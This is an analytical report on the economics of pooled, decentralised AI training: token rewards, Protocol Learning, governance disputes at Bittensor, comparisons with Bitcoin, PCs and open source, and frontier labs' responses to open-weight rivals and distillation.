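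| Price of one TAO | Monthly reward | Left after electricity | Left after electricity and wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $757 (record high, April 2024) | $303 | $248 | $206 |
| $338 (9 April 2026) | $135 | $80 | $38 |
| $262 (10 April 2026) | $105 | $50 | $8 |
| $200 (hypothetical) | $80 | $25 | −$17 |

The token's price fell by just over a fifth between 9 and 10 April, which would have wiped out about four-fifths of this owner's profit, because the costs are in dollars and don't fall with the token. Below $242 the owner loses money overall, but might not notice for a while, because the reward covers the electricity bill until the price drops below $138.

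A lower price would probably shrink the pool without emptying it. If the network pays out a fixed number of tokens, those who stay get a larger share when others leave. With equal contributors:

contributors who can break even = tokens paid per month × token price / monthly cost of one contributor

A pot of 40 TAO a month could support about 140 owners at a price of $338 per TAO, or 108 at $262. Contributors' costs differ, and those with cheap electricity and efficient machines can afford to keep contributing longest. They are more likely to be businesses than individuals with a computer at home.

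The amounts were much larger for Covenant-72B, since each participant needed at least eight B200s. At Infobae's assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour for a data-center chip, renting out eight full-time would bring in roughly $14,000 to $20,000 a month. To match that, a participant would have had to earn 43 to 60 TAO a month at $338 per TAO, or 55 to 77 at $262.

An average round used updates from 17 participants, who together were giving up roughly $245,000 to $343,000 a month in rent. Covenant gave the model away, so any compensation had to come mainly from people buying tokens, presumably because they expected the price to rise. Tokens solve the free-rider problem for contributors by shifting it to investors, who will eventually want the network to earn money.

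### Part-ownership under Protocol Learning

Long wants contributors to earn money from the model itself. Under his scheme, Protocol Learning, contributors receive credentials in proportion to the compute they provide. Nobody can use the finished model without credentials, and credential holders can sell access to customers much as OpenAI sells access to its models. Contributors would then have a reason to train models that people will pay for, and to do so as cheaply as possible.

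The model stays in pieces on the contributors' machines, which work together to answer customers' questions. Long accepts that this costs more than running the model in one data center. Anyone who obtained the full weights could therefore run it for less, so he requires that extracting them cost more than training an equally good model from scratch.

Even if nobody could run the pool's model without credentials, its owners would still face competition from other models. If a developer releases an open-weight model that is just as good, customers can run it without credentials and without paying for the inefficiency of a scattered network. The shares would be worth the most if the pool had trained a better model than anyone else, and pools are far from doing that.

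Payment by compute also gives people a reason to fake the work. Long reports that no effective way exists yet to prove cheaply that a contributor really did a frontier-scale calculation. Even honest machines give slightly different answers because of rounding. His alternative is to have contributors put down a deposit and to repeat a random sample of their calculations. If a false update saves its sender an amount c, a check catches it with probability p, and the sender then loses a deposit of S, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

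p × S > c

If the network checks 1% of updates, the deposit has to be more than 100 times the cost of producing an update. Honest contributors have to tie up that money too, which makes joining harder for people who have a good graphics card but little cash.

Pluralis-8B tested the training system, but only part of the idea of keeping the weights apart. Each contributor's machine held only one stage of the model, so the contributors couldn't assemble all of it. But Pluralis had machines in every stage that regularly saved copies of the stages to cloud storage, so the company could assemble the whole model.

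### Who could join, and who could stop the run

Both projects call their runs "permissionless", which for Pluralis-8B meant that anybody could apply. Pluralis operated a program called the Authorizer to decide whom to admit and which stage each newcomer would work on. It admitted 208 of the 612 clients at some point. Of the requests that failed, 89% arrived while all 60 places were full. Clients who got in waited a median of 5.8 hours.

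The Authorizer also gave each machine a short-lived credential. Pluralis could remove a contributor by refusing to renew the credential, and could change the entry requirements during the run.

Pluralis's share of the hardware gave it even more control. It alone ran the first and last stages, which had about 30% of the pooled compute, and it also had machines in the middle stages, so its total share was higher. Contributors sent their weights to Pluralis's machines, which averaged them and sent back the result. This made engineering sense, because if an unreliable contributor had been doing the averaging and dropped out, no one would have received an update for that part of the model.

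Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", though they want later versions to work without a central organiser. Pluralis could have ended this run by switching off its own machines, so Long's "No-Off Problem" did not arise.

Covenant-72B had no comparable process for admitting participants, but it did require expensive hardware. In an average round, about 24 participants submitted updates, and the run used those of only 17. In the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose which contributors' updates counted and supplied the official copy of the model. They say that later versions could spread these jobs among several validators. Covenant-72B also depended on at least one ordinary corporation, because all its updates went through storage run by Cloudflare, a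 large internet company.

### Covenant's break with Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after the Covenant-72B paper appeared, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, of secretly keeping control of it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's allegations that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, taken away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete and conspicuously sold tokens to pressure it. Suspending the payments would have been the most serious of these actions, because they were the team's income, as Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre exits network as TAO falls 15* points out.

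Steeves denied it the next day. According to The Block, he said he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets, as any investor could. He said the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all of their new tokens. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the allegation about infrastructure meant.

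The two accounts of the payments differ less than they seem to. On Bittensor, buying and selling a subnet's token changes how much new money the subnet receives, so a large investor can reduce its income by selling, without any special powers. It is unclear from what either man said whether Steeves sold enough to matter.

Steeves did not answer Dare's broader charge that he effectively controlled the three-person body that approves changes to the network. Bittensor's own documentation supports part of the charge. According to its *Governance*, privileged changes, including software upgrades, require a group of three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, and "there is no on-chain voting today". The December 2024 version described a Senate of leading token delegates, whose majority had to approve each proposal. One foundation could therefore change the rules under which everyone else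 was working, though this does not prove that Steeves personally controls all three keys or that he used them against Covenant.

After the split, Steeves promised a system that would tie ownership of a subnet to how long people commit their tokens to it. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that outsiders could take over some subnets this way, but only after a privileged transaction switches the feature on. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, warns that a wider reform, a new voting system, is not yet running on the main network, and that its review stage will add no check on the three key-holders until the reviewing bodies have members.

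Covenant's departure was itself a decision by a small group. At least 70 participants had helped train Covenant-72B, and some Bittensor users complained that the company had left without telling its community first. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours of the announcement, so contributors who had kept their earnings in the token lost money in a dispute over which they had no say.

### The precedent of Bitcoin mining

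Bitcoin is Long's example of how much scattered hardware a project can attract by paying contributors, but it is also a warning that the people who own the hardware may not control it.

Bitcoin miners compete to add a block of transactions roughly every ten minutes, and the winner takes the whole reward. A miner with a millionth of the network's computing power would win about once every 19 years. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their computing power and pay out small, regular amounts. A pool with a fifth of the network's power wins about every 50 minutes. Members still own their machines, but the pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into a block.

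Large pools offer the steadiest income, so they attract more members. In June 2014 one pool, GHash.IO, briefly had more than half of all mining power, which would have let it reverse recent payments. Many alarmed miners left, and the pool promised to stay below 40%. By the end of 2023, two other pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together directed more than half of all mining power.

Gauntlet can pay a good contributor in every round, which removes the original reason for pools. But its squared payments reward people for combining their chips, and few individuals own eight B200s, so AI training could still concentrate in the same way.

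AI contributors may also find it harder to leave than Bitcoin miners do. A miner who dislikes a pool can switch the same machine to another one within minutes and keep earning the same coin. Contributors who fall out with the organiser of an AI run can continue the work elsewhere only if they have the weights. Covenant's contributors have them because the company published the model. Under Protocol Learning, contributors wouldn't have them, because the scheme deliberately stops anyone from taking the weights away. That restriction makes the shares valuable, but it also means contributors can't threaten to continue the work elsewhere, which is their best threat against bad management.

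### Spreading decisions as well as hardware

In both runs, contributors could decide whether to take part and, in Covenant's case, how to tune their own machines. The organisers decided nearly everything else. Pluralis chose a collection of educational web pages as the training data. Covenant's team chose the text, the training schedule and how to train the chat version, and decided to publish the weights. Bittensor and the designers of Gauntlet set the rules for dividing revenue.

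Contributors could vote on such things, but a project would have to decide how to count the votes. With one vote per person, people would have a reason to register several times. Gauntlet already had to guard against this, even though it was only handing out money. Checking identities would prevent it, but whoever did the checking would again control who can take part.

Votes in proportion to compute would favour whoever owns the most chips. The whole Pluralis-8B pool had about the same advertised speed as 40 H100s, so a company that joined with 41 H100s could have outvoted everyone else combined. Pluralis happened to exclude H100s, but Long expects that large centralised clusters will be able to join decentralised runs and earn ownership of the models. His credentials are also transferable, so if they carried votes, somebody who wanted to control a model could wait until the contributors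 had trained it and then buy their credentials.

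## What did personal computers and open-source software change?

Long uses Bitcoin mining to argue for pooled training, while Jake Brukhman uses the history of computing. In his July 2026 essay for Fair Observer, Brukhman recalls that IBM once thought serious computing required mainframes, the large central machines that only big organisations could afford to run. He writes that personal computers ended that assumption, and that the internet and open-source software followed the same pattern. Each looked marginal at first, then beat the incumbents with a different design instead of a bigger version of the old one. He expects networks of independent contributors to do the same to AI data centers.

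Brukhman has a financial interest in Pluralis. *Our Investment in Pluralis*, which he wrote with Braathen and Sharma, announced that their firm, CoinFund, had funded the company in 2024 and was co-leading its next round. Weiss (2025) quotes him telling *Fortune* that Pluralis would "change the world" if its approach worked. The Pluralis-8B run is one of his two main pieces of evidence. He says it used thousands of graphics chips, but Avraham and colleagues counted only 330 contributed machines.

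His stake doesn't make the comparison wrong, but the comparison does combine two rather different cases. People bought personal computers to use on their own, while open-source software was a way for people to build something together.

### When bigger computers were cheaper

Early computer buyers had a good economic reason to centralise. In 1953 Herbert Grosch proposed a rule that became known as Grosch's law, which The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes in its original form. To do a calculation ten times as cheaply, he said, you must do it a hundred times as fast. In other words:

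cost of a computer ∝ √speed

A machine 100 times as fast costs only ten times as much, so each calculation costs a tenth of what it did before. Put the other way round, speed grows with the square of the money spent. If an organisation splits a budget B equally among n computers, then:

total speed ∝ n × (B/n)² = B²/n

Ten small computers would therefore do only a tenth of the work of one large computer bought for the same total price. Anyone who believed this would buy the largest computer they could keep in full use and have everyone share it.

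The evidence for Grosch's law was always a bit weak. Kenneth Knight analysed computers from 1944 to 1967 and got an overall result close to the law, but The Shape of Code notes that the individual years don't fit it well. *Grosch’s law re-revisited* later found that the law held among computers of similar size and power but not between different classes of computer. For the 1980s, *Economies of scale in computing* found no economies of scale. Twice the money bought about twice the computing, so ten small machines could do about as much as one big machine for the same total price.

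Personal computers became popular as small machines were losing their cost disadvantage against large ones. Pooled training still has a similar disadvantage, because splitting a run among more copies of a model wastes more of the compute.

### What held IBM's customers

Cheap calculation was only part of IBM's strength. In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of compatible computers. A company that outgrew its machine could buy a larger one and keep its programs and data, which made switching to another manufacturer expensive. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) report in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* that the System/360 earned more than any other computer product line for over two decades. They also credit IBM's sales force, which knew its corporate customers extremely well. IBM was rarely first with a new technology, but it was very good at turning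 other people's inventions into products those customers wanted.

IBM also gave its software away. According to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*, free programs helped it sell machines, and members of a users' group called SHARE had been exchanging others since 1955. Free software hurt independent software companies, which had to charge for their work. Rivals objected, and in the late 1960s the US Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against IBM. In 1969 IBM "unbundled" many of its programs, selling them as products separate from the hardware.

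Campbell-Kelly (1995) puts the combined turnover of all American software companies in 1970 at under $500 million, about 3.7% of the computer business. The industry began to grow significantly after IBM unbundled its software from its hardware, so legal pressure had opened part of IBM's market years before home computers. The episode also complicates the idea that free software weakens incumbents, because in the 1960s the dominant company benefited from giving software away.

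### New users came first

*Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) examines thirty years of the industry and concludes that the important competition was between platforms, not firms. A platform is a set of compatible hardware and software for which people write programs. New platforms first served customers whom the established ones didn't, and competed for the established platforms' customers only after they had grown. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this indirect entry.

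Minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, took this route. Digital Equipment Corporation first sold them to engineers, and its VAX machines later began to attract IBM's corporate customers. IBM responded with the 4300, which was only partly compatible with its mainframes because the designers had to satisfy several divisions. It also cost more than a VAX, and most buyers rejected it.

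The first personal computers sold mainly to hobbyists and people who wanted to play games. Until about 1979, IBM's managers had no commercial reason to worry about them. Then office workers began buying them to run VisiCalc, a spreadsheet for the Apple II, and word processors such as WordStar. Many of these buyers worked for IBM's customers.

To move quickly, IBM set up a separate unit in Boca Raton, Florida, and exempted it from the company's slow approval process. According to Two Thirds Done (2021), the unit used parts that other companies already made, including an Intel processor, and licensed its operating system from Microsoft so that it could launch within a year. The IBM PC went on sale in 1981. The business grew to $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

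IBM's entry into PCs is decent evidence that outsiders can change what a dominant company does. IBM gave up its usual methods because small companies had shown that the market existed. But it did so only once those companies were reaching its customers, and because it saw an opportunity. Bresnahan and colleagues find that PCs posed no immediate threat to mainframes in 1980. The serious challenge to IBM's core business came about a decade later, and much more from makers of minicomputers and workstations than from PC companies.

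IBM then lost control of the PC market for reasons that had little to do with the cost of computing. Corporate customers who had problems with IBM's PCs began to doubt the quality of its mainframes too. Mainframe managers wanted PCs designed around IBM's proprietary standards to help sell mainframes. Senior management eventually settled the conflict by putting the mainframe business in charge of the PC business, and IBM lost its lead in setting PC standards. Its mainframe business still kept it the world's largest and most profitable computer company for some time.

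When the internet arrived, Microsoft similarly built a separate engineering group of more than 4,000 people, then folded it back into the existing organisation because an open internet might have weakened Windows. Microsoft won the largest share of the browser market and remained dominant in PC software, but it had little part in the mass-market internet businesses that followed.

Brukhman is right that even well-managed incumbents can miss the next big market, but in both of these cases the newcomers started outside the incumbents' existing markets. A pool that trains a general-purpose chatbot competes for the leaders' existing customers with a weaker product. Brukhman's other suggestion, that open communities should train specialised models for fields such as biology and materials science, is much closer to how the PC succeeded.

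### Where the profit went

IBM built its PC from parts that other companies could also buy, so rivals were soon selling "clones", machines that ran the same software. In its own history of the System/360, IBM says its decision to allow clones launched the PC industry.

In the early 1990s, Michael Slater wrote in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report* that the commodity market offered buyers a great variety of computers at incredibly low prices. But manufacturers' margins were so thin that they had little money for research, and the demand for standard products made it risky to try anything unusual.

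Much of the profit from PCs went to Intel, according to Microprocessor Report's *Intel's Predicament* (1994). Intel was also the only company that could invest enough to improve the PC's design. As millions of people gained their own computers, Intel and Microsoft took over the technical leadership that IBM had lost, and with it control of the industry. Buyers could easily switch PC brands, but they could not easily switch away from the processor design and operating system that most PC software required.

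Large computers also came back, built from the same kind of chip that had made small ones possible. *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007) describes how clusters of microprocessors replaced the older types from the mid-1980s. A big cluster doesn't benefit from Grosch's law, because its processors are no better value than anyone else's. The Shape of Code explains that its owner saves money through bulk discounts and by spreading fixed costs over many machines.

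These advantages belong to large owners, so better small computers don't remove them. Personal computers made computing widely available, but the hyperscalers still ended up with most of the world's AI compute. They also have fast connections between their chips, which gives them an advantage in training.

### Why people write free software

A program is open source if anybody may read, change and pass on its source code, the instructions that programmers write. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why thousands of skilled programmers would give such work away. They doubted that altruism explained much, since many of the beneficiaries were large corporations. They treated the decision like any other:

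net benefit = (benefit now − cost now) + (benefit later − cost later)

Contributors to open-source software get some of the benefit immediately. The first contributors to Apache, a program that delivers web pages, were nearly all administrators trying to fix their own websites. They would have had to solve these problems anyway, and sharing the solutions took little extra effort. Later benefits include reputation and better jobs. Other programmers can read the code, see who wrote it and judge how clever it is, which they can't do with most work inside a company. Apache credits everyone who helps, even people who only report a fault, and IBM and other companies hired a number of its contributors.

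Open-source development worked well enough to beat some of the largest software companies. In November 2000, 59.7% of the websites in a survey of nearly 24 million internet domains used the open-source web server Apache, compared with 20.2% for Microsoft's web server. Linux, an operating system that the student Linus Torvalds started in 1991, had about a hundred users after one year and half a million in 1994.

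Neither motive carries over well to donating compute. Contributors to a training run don't fix a problem of their own by calculating one more update. A graphics card does the same arithmetic whoever owns it, so an employer learns nothing about someone's talent from the fact that they lent one. That helps explain why pooled projects have turned to tokens and promises of part-ownership, which Apache never needed.

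Much open-source code also came from a small share of contributors. Lerner and Tirole cite an analysis of 3,149 projects with nearly 13,000 contributors, in which more than three-quarters of the people had contributed only once and the top tenth had written 72% of the code. In Apache, 15 developers made between 83% and 91% of the changes. Torvalds kept the final say over Linux, but his power was limited because anyone unhappy with his decisions could copy the code and start a rival version, known as a fork.

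Some open-source projects attracted little outside help. In 1998 the browser company Netscape released part of its code under the name Mozilla, and outside developers posted only about two dozen contributions in the first year. The parts of the program were so interdependent that an outsider could hardly change one without understanding the rest. Netscape's initial licence, which would have let it turn volunteers' work back into a private product, probably discouraged contributors too. Netscape eventually had to restructure the program into more independent pieces.

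### Who pays for it and who profits

Companies soon began paying people to work on open-source software. Torvalds took a job at the chip company Transmeta and spent about half his time on Linux. Hewlett-Packard released some of its code to help programmers adapt Linux to its processors. Red Hat sold technical support and versions of Linux that were easier to install.

Lerner and Tirole explain this with complements, products that people use together. Suppose a customer will pay up to $100 for a processor and an operating system together. The processor can sell for at most $60 if the operating system costs $40, but for up to $100 if the operating system is free. Intel would therefore have gained if Linux had replaced Windows on PCs. IBM had given away software with its mainframes for the same reason.

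A company that improves free software also helps its competitors, so Lerner and Tirole expected corporate support to remain limited unless the beneficiaries organised a consortium. Companies have since done roughly that, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reports that the foundation now has about 1,500 member companies, which support a wide range of projects.

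To estimate the value of open-source software, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School calculated that rewriting every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion, The Decoder reports. If each company had to write the packages it uses for itself, the total would be $8.8 trillion, over 2,000 times as much. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) puts the larger figure between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion and attributes 96% of that value to about 3,000 programmers.

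The $8.8 trillion figure is an odd measure of savings. Without open-source software, one company would write an operating system and sell it to the others, as Microsoft did, for far less than each of them would spend writing its own. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, called the study "fundamentally flawed" and pointed out that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it. The smaller number is more useful here because it suggests how little it cost to produce software that nearly every company now uses.

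Cloud companies are especially well placed to profit from open-source software. They rent out computers, which free software makes more useful without adding to the customer's bill, and they can charge for access to open-source programs running on their own servers. Some licences, including Apache's, let them keep any improvements private. The stricter General Public License, which covers Linux, requires a company to share its changes only if it distributes the software, and selling access over the internet generally doesn't count as distribution. Volunteers and rival companies can therefore end up improving a product while the owner of the data center earns most of the money from it.

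### How model training compares

Lerner and Tirole considered whether open source could spread to other industries and were doubtful about those with large teams and high capital costs. They gave the example of drug development, where testing is very expensive and the work may not divide into small independent pieces. A programmer needed little more than the computer already on the desk. In this respect, training a frontier model looks more like developing a drug than writing software, though the reverse seems true of adapting a finished model.

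| Question | Personal computers | Open-source software | Training a frontier model | Adapting an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small unit useful alone? | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
| Can people work without constant communication? | Yes | Yes, if the code divides well | For minutes at a time | Yes |
| Do small contributions improve a shared copy? | Mostly through shared software | Yes | Only within a coordinated run | Seldom |
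| Does quality depend on total spending? | Not for most tasks | Partly, but old work keeps its value | Heavily | Mostly on what the original developer spent |

An Apple II was far weaker than a mainframe, but an accountant with VisiCalc could do a day's work on it even if nobody else owned one. A single gaming card has no comparable use in pre-training. At the speed assumed earlier for a gaming card in a pool, one card would need more than 20 years to do the arithmetic for Pluralis-8B, a small model by current standards. If its owner joins a pooled run instead, the card's updates are useful only if enough other people contribute theirs.

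The contributors also have to synchronize their work often. Covenant-72B's participants could work alone for only 20 minutes at a time, whereas a Linux programmer can work alone for weeks before sending in a few hundred lines. A neural network is even harder to divide than the original Mozilla code, because changing one group of weights changes which values work best for the others. A project therefore can't give one volunteer the weights for French and another the weights for arithmetic. The main exception is reinforcement learning, which is easier to divide.

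Small improvements accumulate in open-source software because they all go into the same program. Someone fixes a fault, the maintainers check the fix, and every later version includes it. People who adapt open-weight models mostly create separate copies, each better at a particular job. Combining a thousand of these copies doesn't reliably produce a model that is good at all thousand jobs. Adjustments to the old weights also don't carry over when the original developer trains a new model from scratch. And maintainers can't inspect a change to a model's weights the way they can inspect a change to a program's code.

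Unlike a model itself, the programs and datasets used to train and test it can improve through ordinary open-source work. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both depended on methods that other researchers had published. This sharing lets developers get more from each dollar of compute, but someone still has to pay for the compute.

The comparison fails most clearly on total spending. Rewriting all widely used open-source software would cost about what Anthropic spent on compute in under six weeks of the third quarter of 2026. Open-source projects could also build up their software slowly. Contributions to Sendmail, a program that delivers email, kept their value for years. Eric Allman rewrote it in 1993, and in 2000 it still handled about three-quarters of all internet email.

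Compute doesn't keep its value nearly as well. Suppose people contribute a steady amount S to training every year, and reaching a given level of performance gets 3.6 times cheaper each year, the rate that the figures from Pilz and colleagues imply for image recognition. A contribution made t years ago then achieves only as much as a current one that is 3.6^*t* times smaller. Adding up all past contributions, however far back they go, gives:

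total in today's terms = S / ln 3.6 ≈ 0.78 × S

Decades of steady contributions would be worth less than ten months of contributions at today's prices and with today's methods. To catch up with a richer laboratory, a pool has to raise a comparable amount of compute within a few months, whereas Linux could catch up with commercial operating systems gradually.

### Running and adapting finished models

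The comparison works much better once somebody else has trained the model. Brukhman writes that laptops with Apple's M5 chips can run and fine-tune serious AI models without a data center or anyone's permission. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula. The gaming card that would need more than 20 years to train the model from scratch could fine-tune it in about four hours, if the method used fits in the card's memory.

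A home computer is therefore useful for AI in much the way the Apple II was useful for accounts. Its owner can experiment with tasks that a large company would consider too small, and can keep confidential data on the machine. Epoch AI found that the best models for a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, which suggests that they are already good enough for many uses. If a new market grows around such models, it could eventually draw customers away from the leading companies, as indirect entry did in computing.

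But Brukhman goes on to call the laptop a "viable node in the AI race", which conflates control over one's own computer with a role in developing the next generation of technology. PC owners could choose their programs and write new ones, but they couldn't make the next Intel processor, and owning a PC gave them no say in its design.

Many AI startups, like PC makers in 1992, depend on another company to improve the most important part of their product. By some estimates that Brukhman cites, about 80% of AI startups in the United States build on Chinese open-weight models, which can be up to 90% cheaper to use than closed ones. He also notes that Alibaba, one of the main Chinese developers, has released three closed models in a row.

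## How do leading firms respond when others can train or copy capable models?

A frontier developer can charge a premium for a new model only until customers can get one about as good elsewhere. Competitors shorten that period by training comparable models or copying the leader's. If they do this quickly enough, the leader can't earn back the cost of an expensive training run and has to change its strategy.

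### What a shorter lead costs

Suppose a run costs F, and the resulting model earns an extra m a month during a lead of T months. Then:

gain from the run = m × T − F

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026. If the model earns an extra $300 million for each month it leads, the developer needs a five-month lead to break even. A twelve-month lead brings in $3.6 billion, more than twice the cost, while a four-month lead brings in $1.2 billion, a loss of $300 million.

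A close follower can push a leader's spending up or down, depending on how far additional spending would extend the lead. Suppose another $500 million would extend the four-month lead to seven months. The developer would spend $2 billion and earn $2.1 billion, turning its loss into a small profit. If the same $500 million added only one month, it would bring in $300 million, and the developer would do better not to spend it.

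The leader also has to pay for training runs more often when followers catch up faster. If followers are always twelve months behind, one run a year is enough to keep the premium, but if they are four months behind, it takes three, which together cost $4.5 billion and still earn only $3.6 billion.

The example leaves out the fact that customers don't all switch on the day a rival catches up, which helps the leader. It also leaves out the cost of experiments, which hurts the leader. Developers spend more on experiments than on final runs, so their total spending is much larger than F.

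Matsuoka expects a frontier training run to cost $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. A firm with a four-month lead would have to earn an extra $4.5 billion to $9.5 billion a month to recover that cost. He also expects the cost of matching the previous frontier to fall towards $5 million, although that assumes somebody keeps releasing strong open-weight models for others to start from.

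### Can developers with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways developers with much less compute might keep up: inventing better methods, imitating the leaders' methods and distilling the leaders' models.

Firms with less compute probably don't have an advantage in inventing new methods. The shortage pushes their researchers to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But testing new ideas also takes compute, and leading firms can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google came up with many of the most important recent methods, including reasoning models.

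Imitation can be quick. A small academic team came fairly close to Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with about half the compute. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of Epoch AI's very rough guess for o1. But even a follower that learns a new method on the day it is released has to train a model, which might take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their work. MiniMax and Zhipu use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy other developers' results.

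Distillation looks more useful, since about 4 billion tokens of R1's output were enough to teach smaller models much of its reasoning. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. That is a lot for post-training but less than 1% of the 18 trillion tokens planned for the open Marin model, so a developer that distils still needs a pre-trained model to start from.

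The amount of compute that distillation saves varies a great deal with the test. Distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on a science benchmark and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics benchmark. Small models also learn less from the same teacher. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

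Epoch AI thinks distillation might reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It concludes that followers can narrow the gap but probably can't close it, though it doesn't rule out a surprise.

Distillation could shorten the leader's head start considerably even if it saved only part of the compute needed for training. If training got cheaper as fast as it did for image recognition, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 22 months behind. If distillation cut the compute that developer needed by a factor of four, the effective gap would shrink from tenfold to 2.5-fold, and the delay to about nine months.

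### How far behind open-weight models are

The measured lag is shorter than that. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models released between January and May 2026 trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on two narrower tests later in the year, about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking.

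CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading US models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now called Z.ai) released in June, was about as capable as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. The most recent overall figure, from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (December 2026), puts the best Chinese models, most of them open, six and a half months behind, though China has roughly a sixteenth of America's computing power.

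Much of the disagreement about how far open models lag comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer lag may be closer to what customers experience on unfamiliar work.

A leading firm can lose its price premium on everyday writing and coding but keep it on the hardest work. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a comparison based on users' preferences and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed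 models did so in 20 on average.

The gap between the leading American and Chinese models may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one widely used index, against 47 for the best Chinese model, and suggested that the lag could reach nine months. Part of the difference comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

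The best current estimate of the lag seems to be six or seven months. In the earlier example, six and a half months would bring in $1.95 billion, enough to pay for a $1.5 billion training run. But the leading firms' closest competitors are usually each other, so they have to share whatever premium they can charge over open-weight models.

### Competing on price and owning the machines

Chinese open-weight models have spurred American companies to cut prices and build cheaper models of their own, according to TechCentral.ie. Many customers want cheaper models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. Anysphere, which makes the coding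 tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Followers earn much less than the leading firms. 80,000 Hours points out that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. OpenRouter's figures give a skewed picture of the market because they leave out most Claude users and any company that runs open-weight models on its own machines.

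Matsuoka sees two ways for a closed developer to make money in such a market. It can keep charging a high price to the minority of customers who need the best model, or it can sell to everyone else at thin margins. The first works only if premium prices stay high, and software that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model could lower them.

Cloud companies have another defence, because a rival that copies a model still needs machines to run it. The main cost of generating text is moving data through a chip's memory. Matsuoka estimates that in 2026 this costs 5.4 cents per million gigabytes on chips whose owner has written off the purchase price, and 17.4 cents on newly bought ones.

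Owners of older chips can undercut a newcomer, whichever model the customer chooses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft benefit most, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Google can also put its models into Gmail and its other popular products. These companies owned their clouds and products long before the followers appeared, so integration is more an advantage they already had than a response.

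### Blocking copies and holding models back

Closed developers have also tried to stop followers from learning from their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting Claude's answers. Just Security puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fake accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

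On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency officially accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed which models each had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

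Chinese officials had already answered similar charges. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy dismissed a White House accusation in April as "pure slander". Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Several leading Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress.

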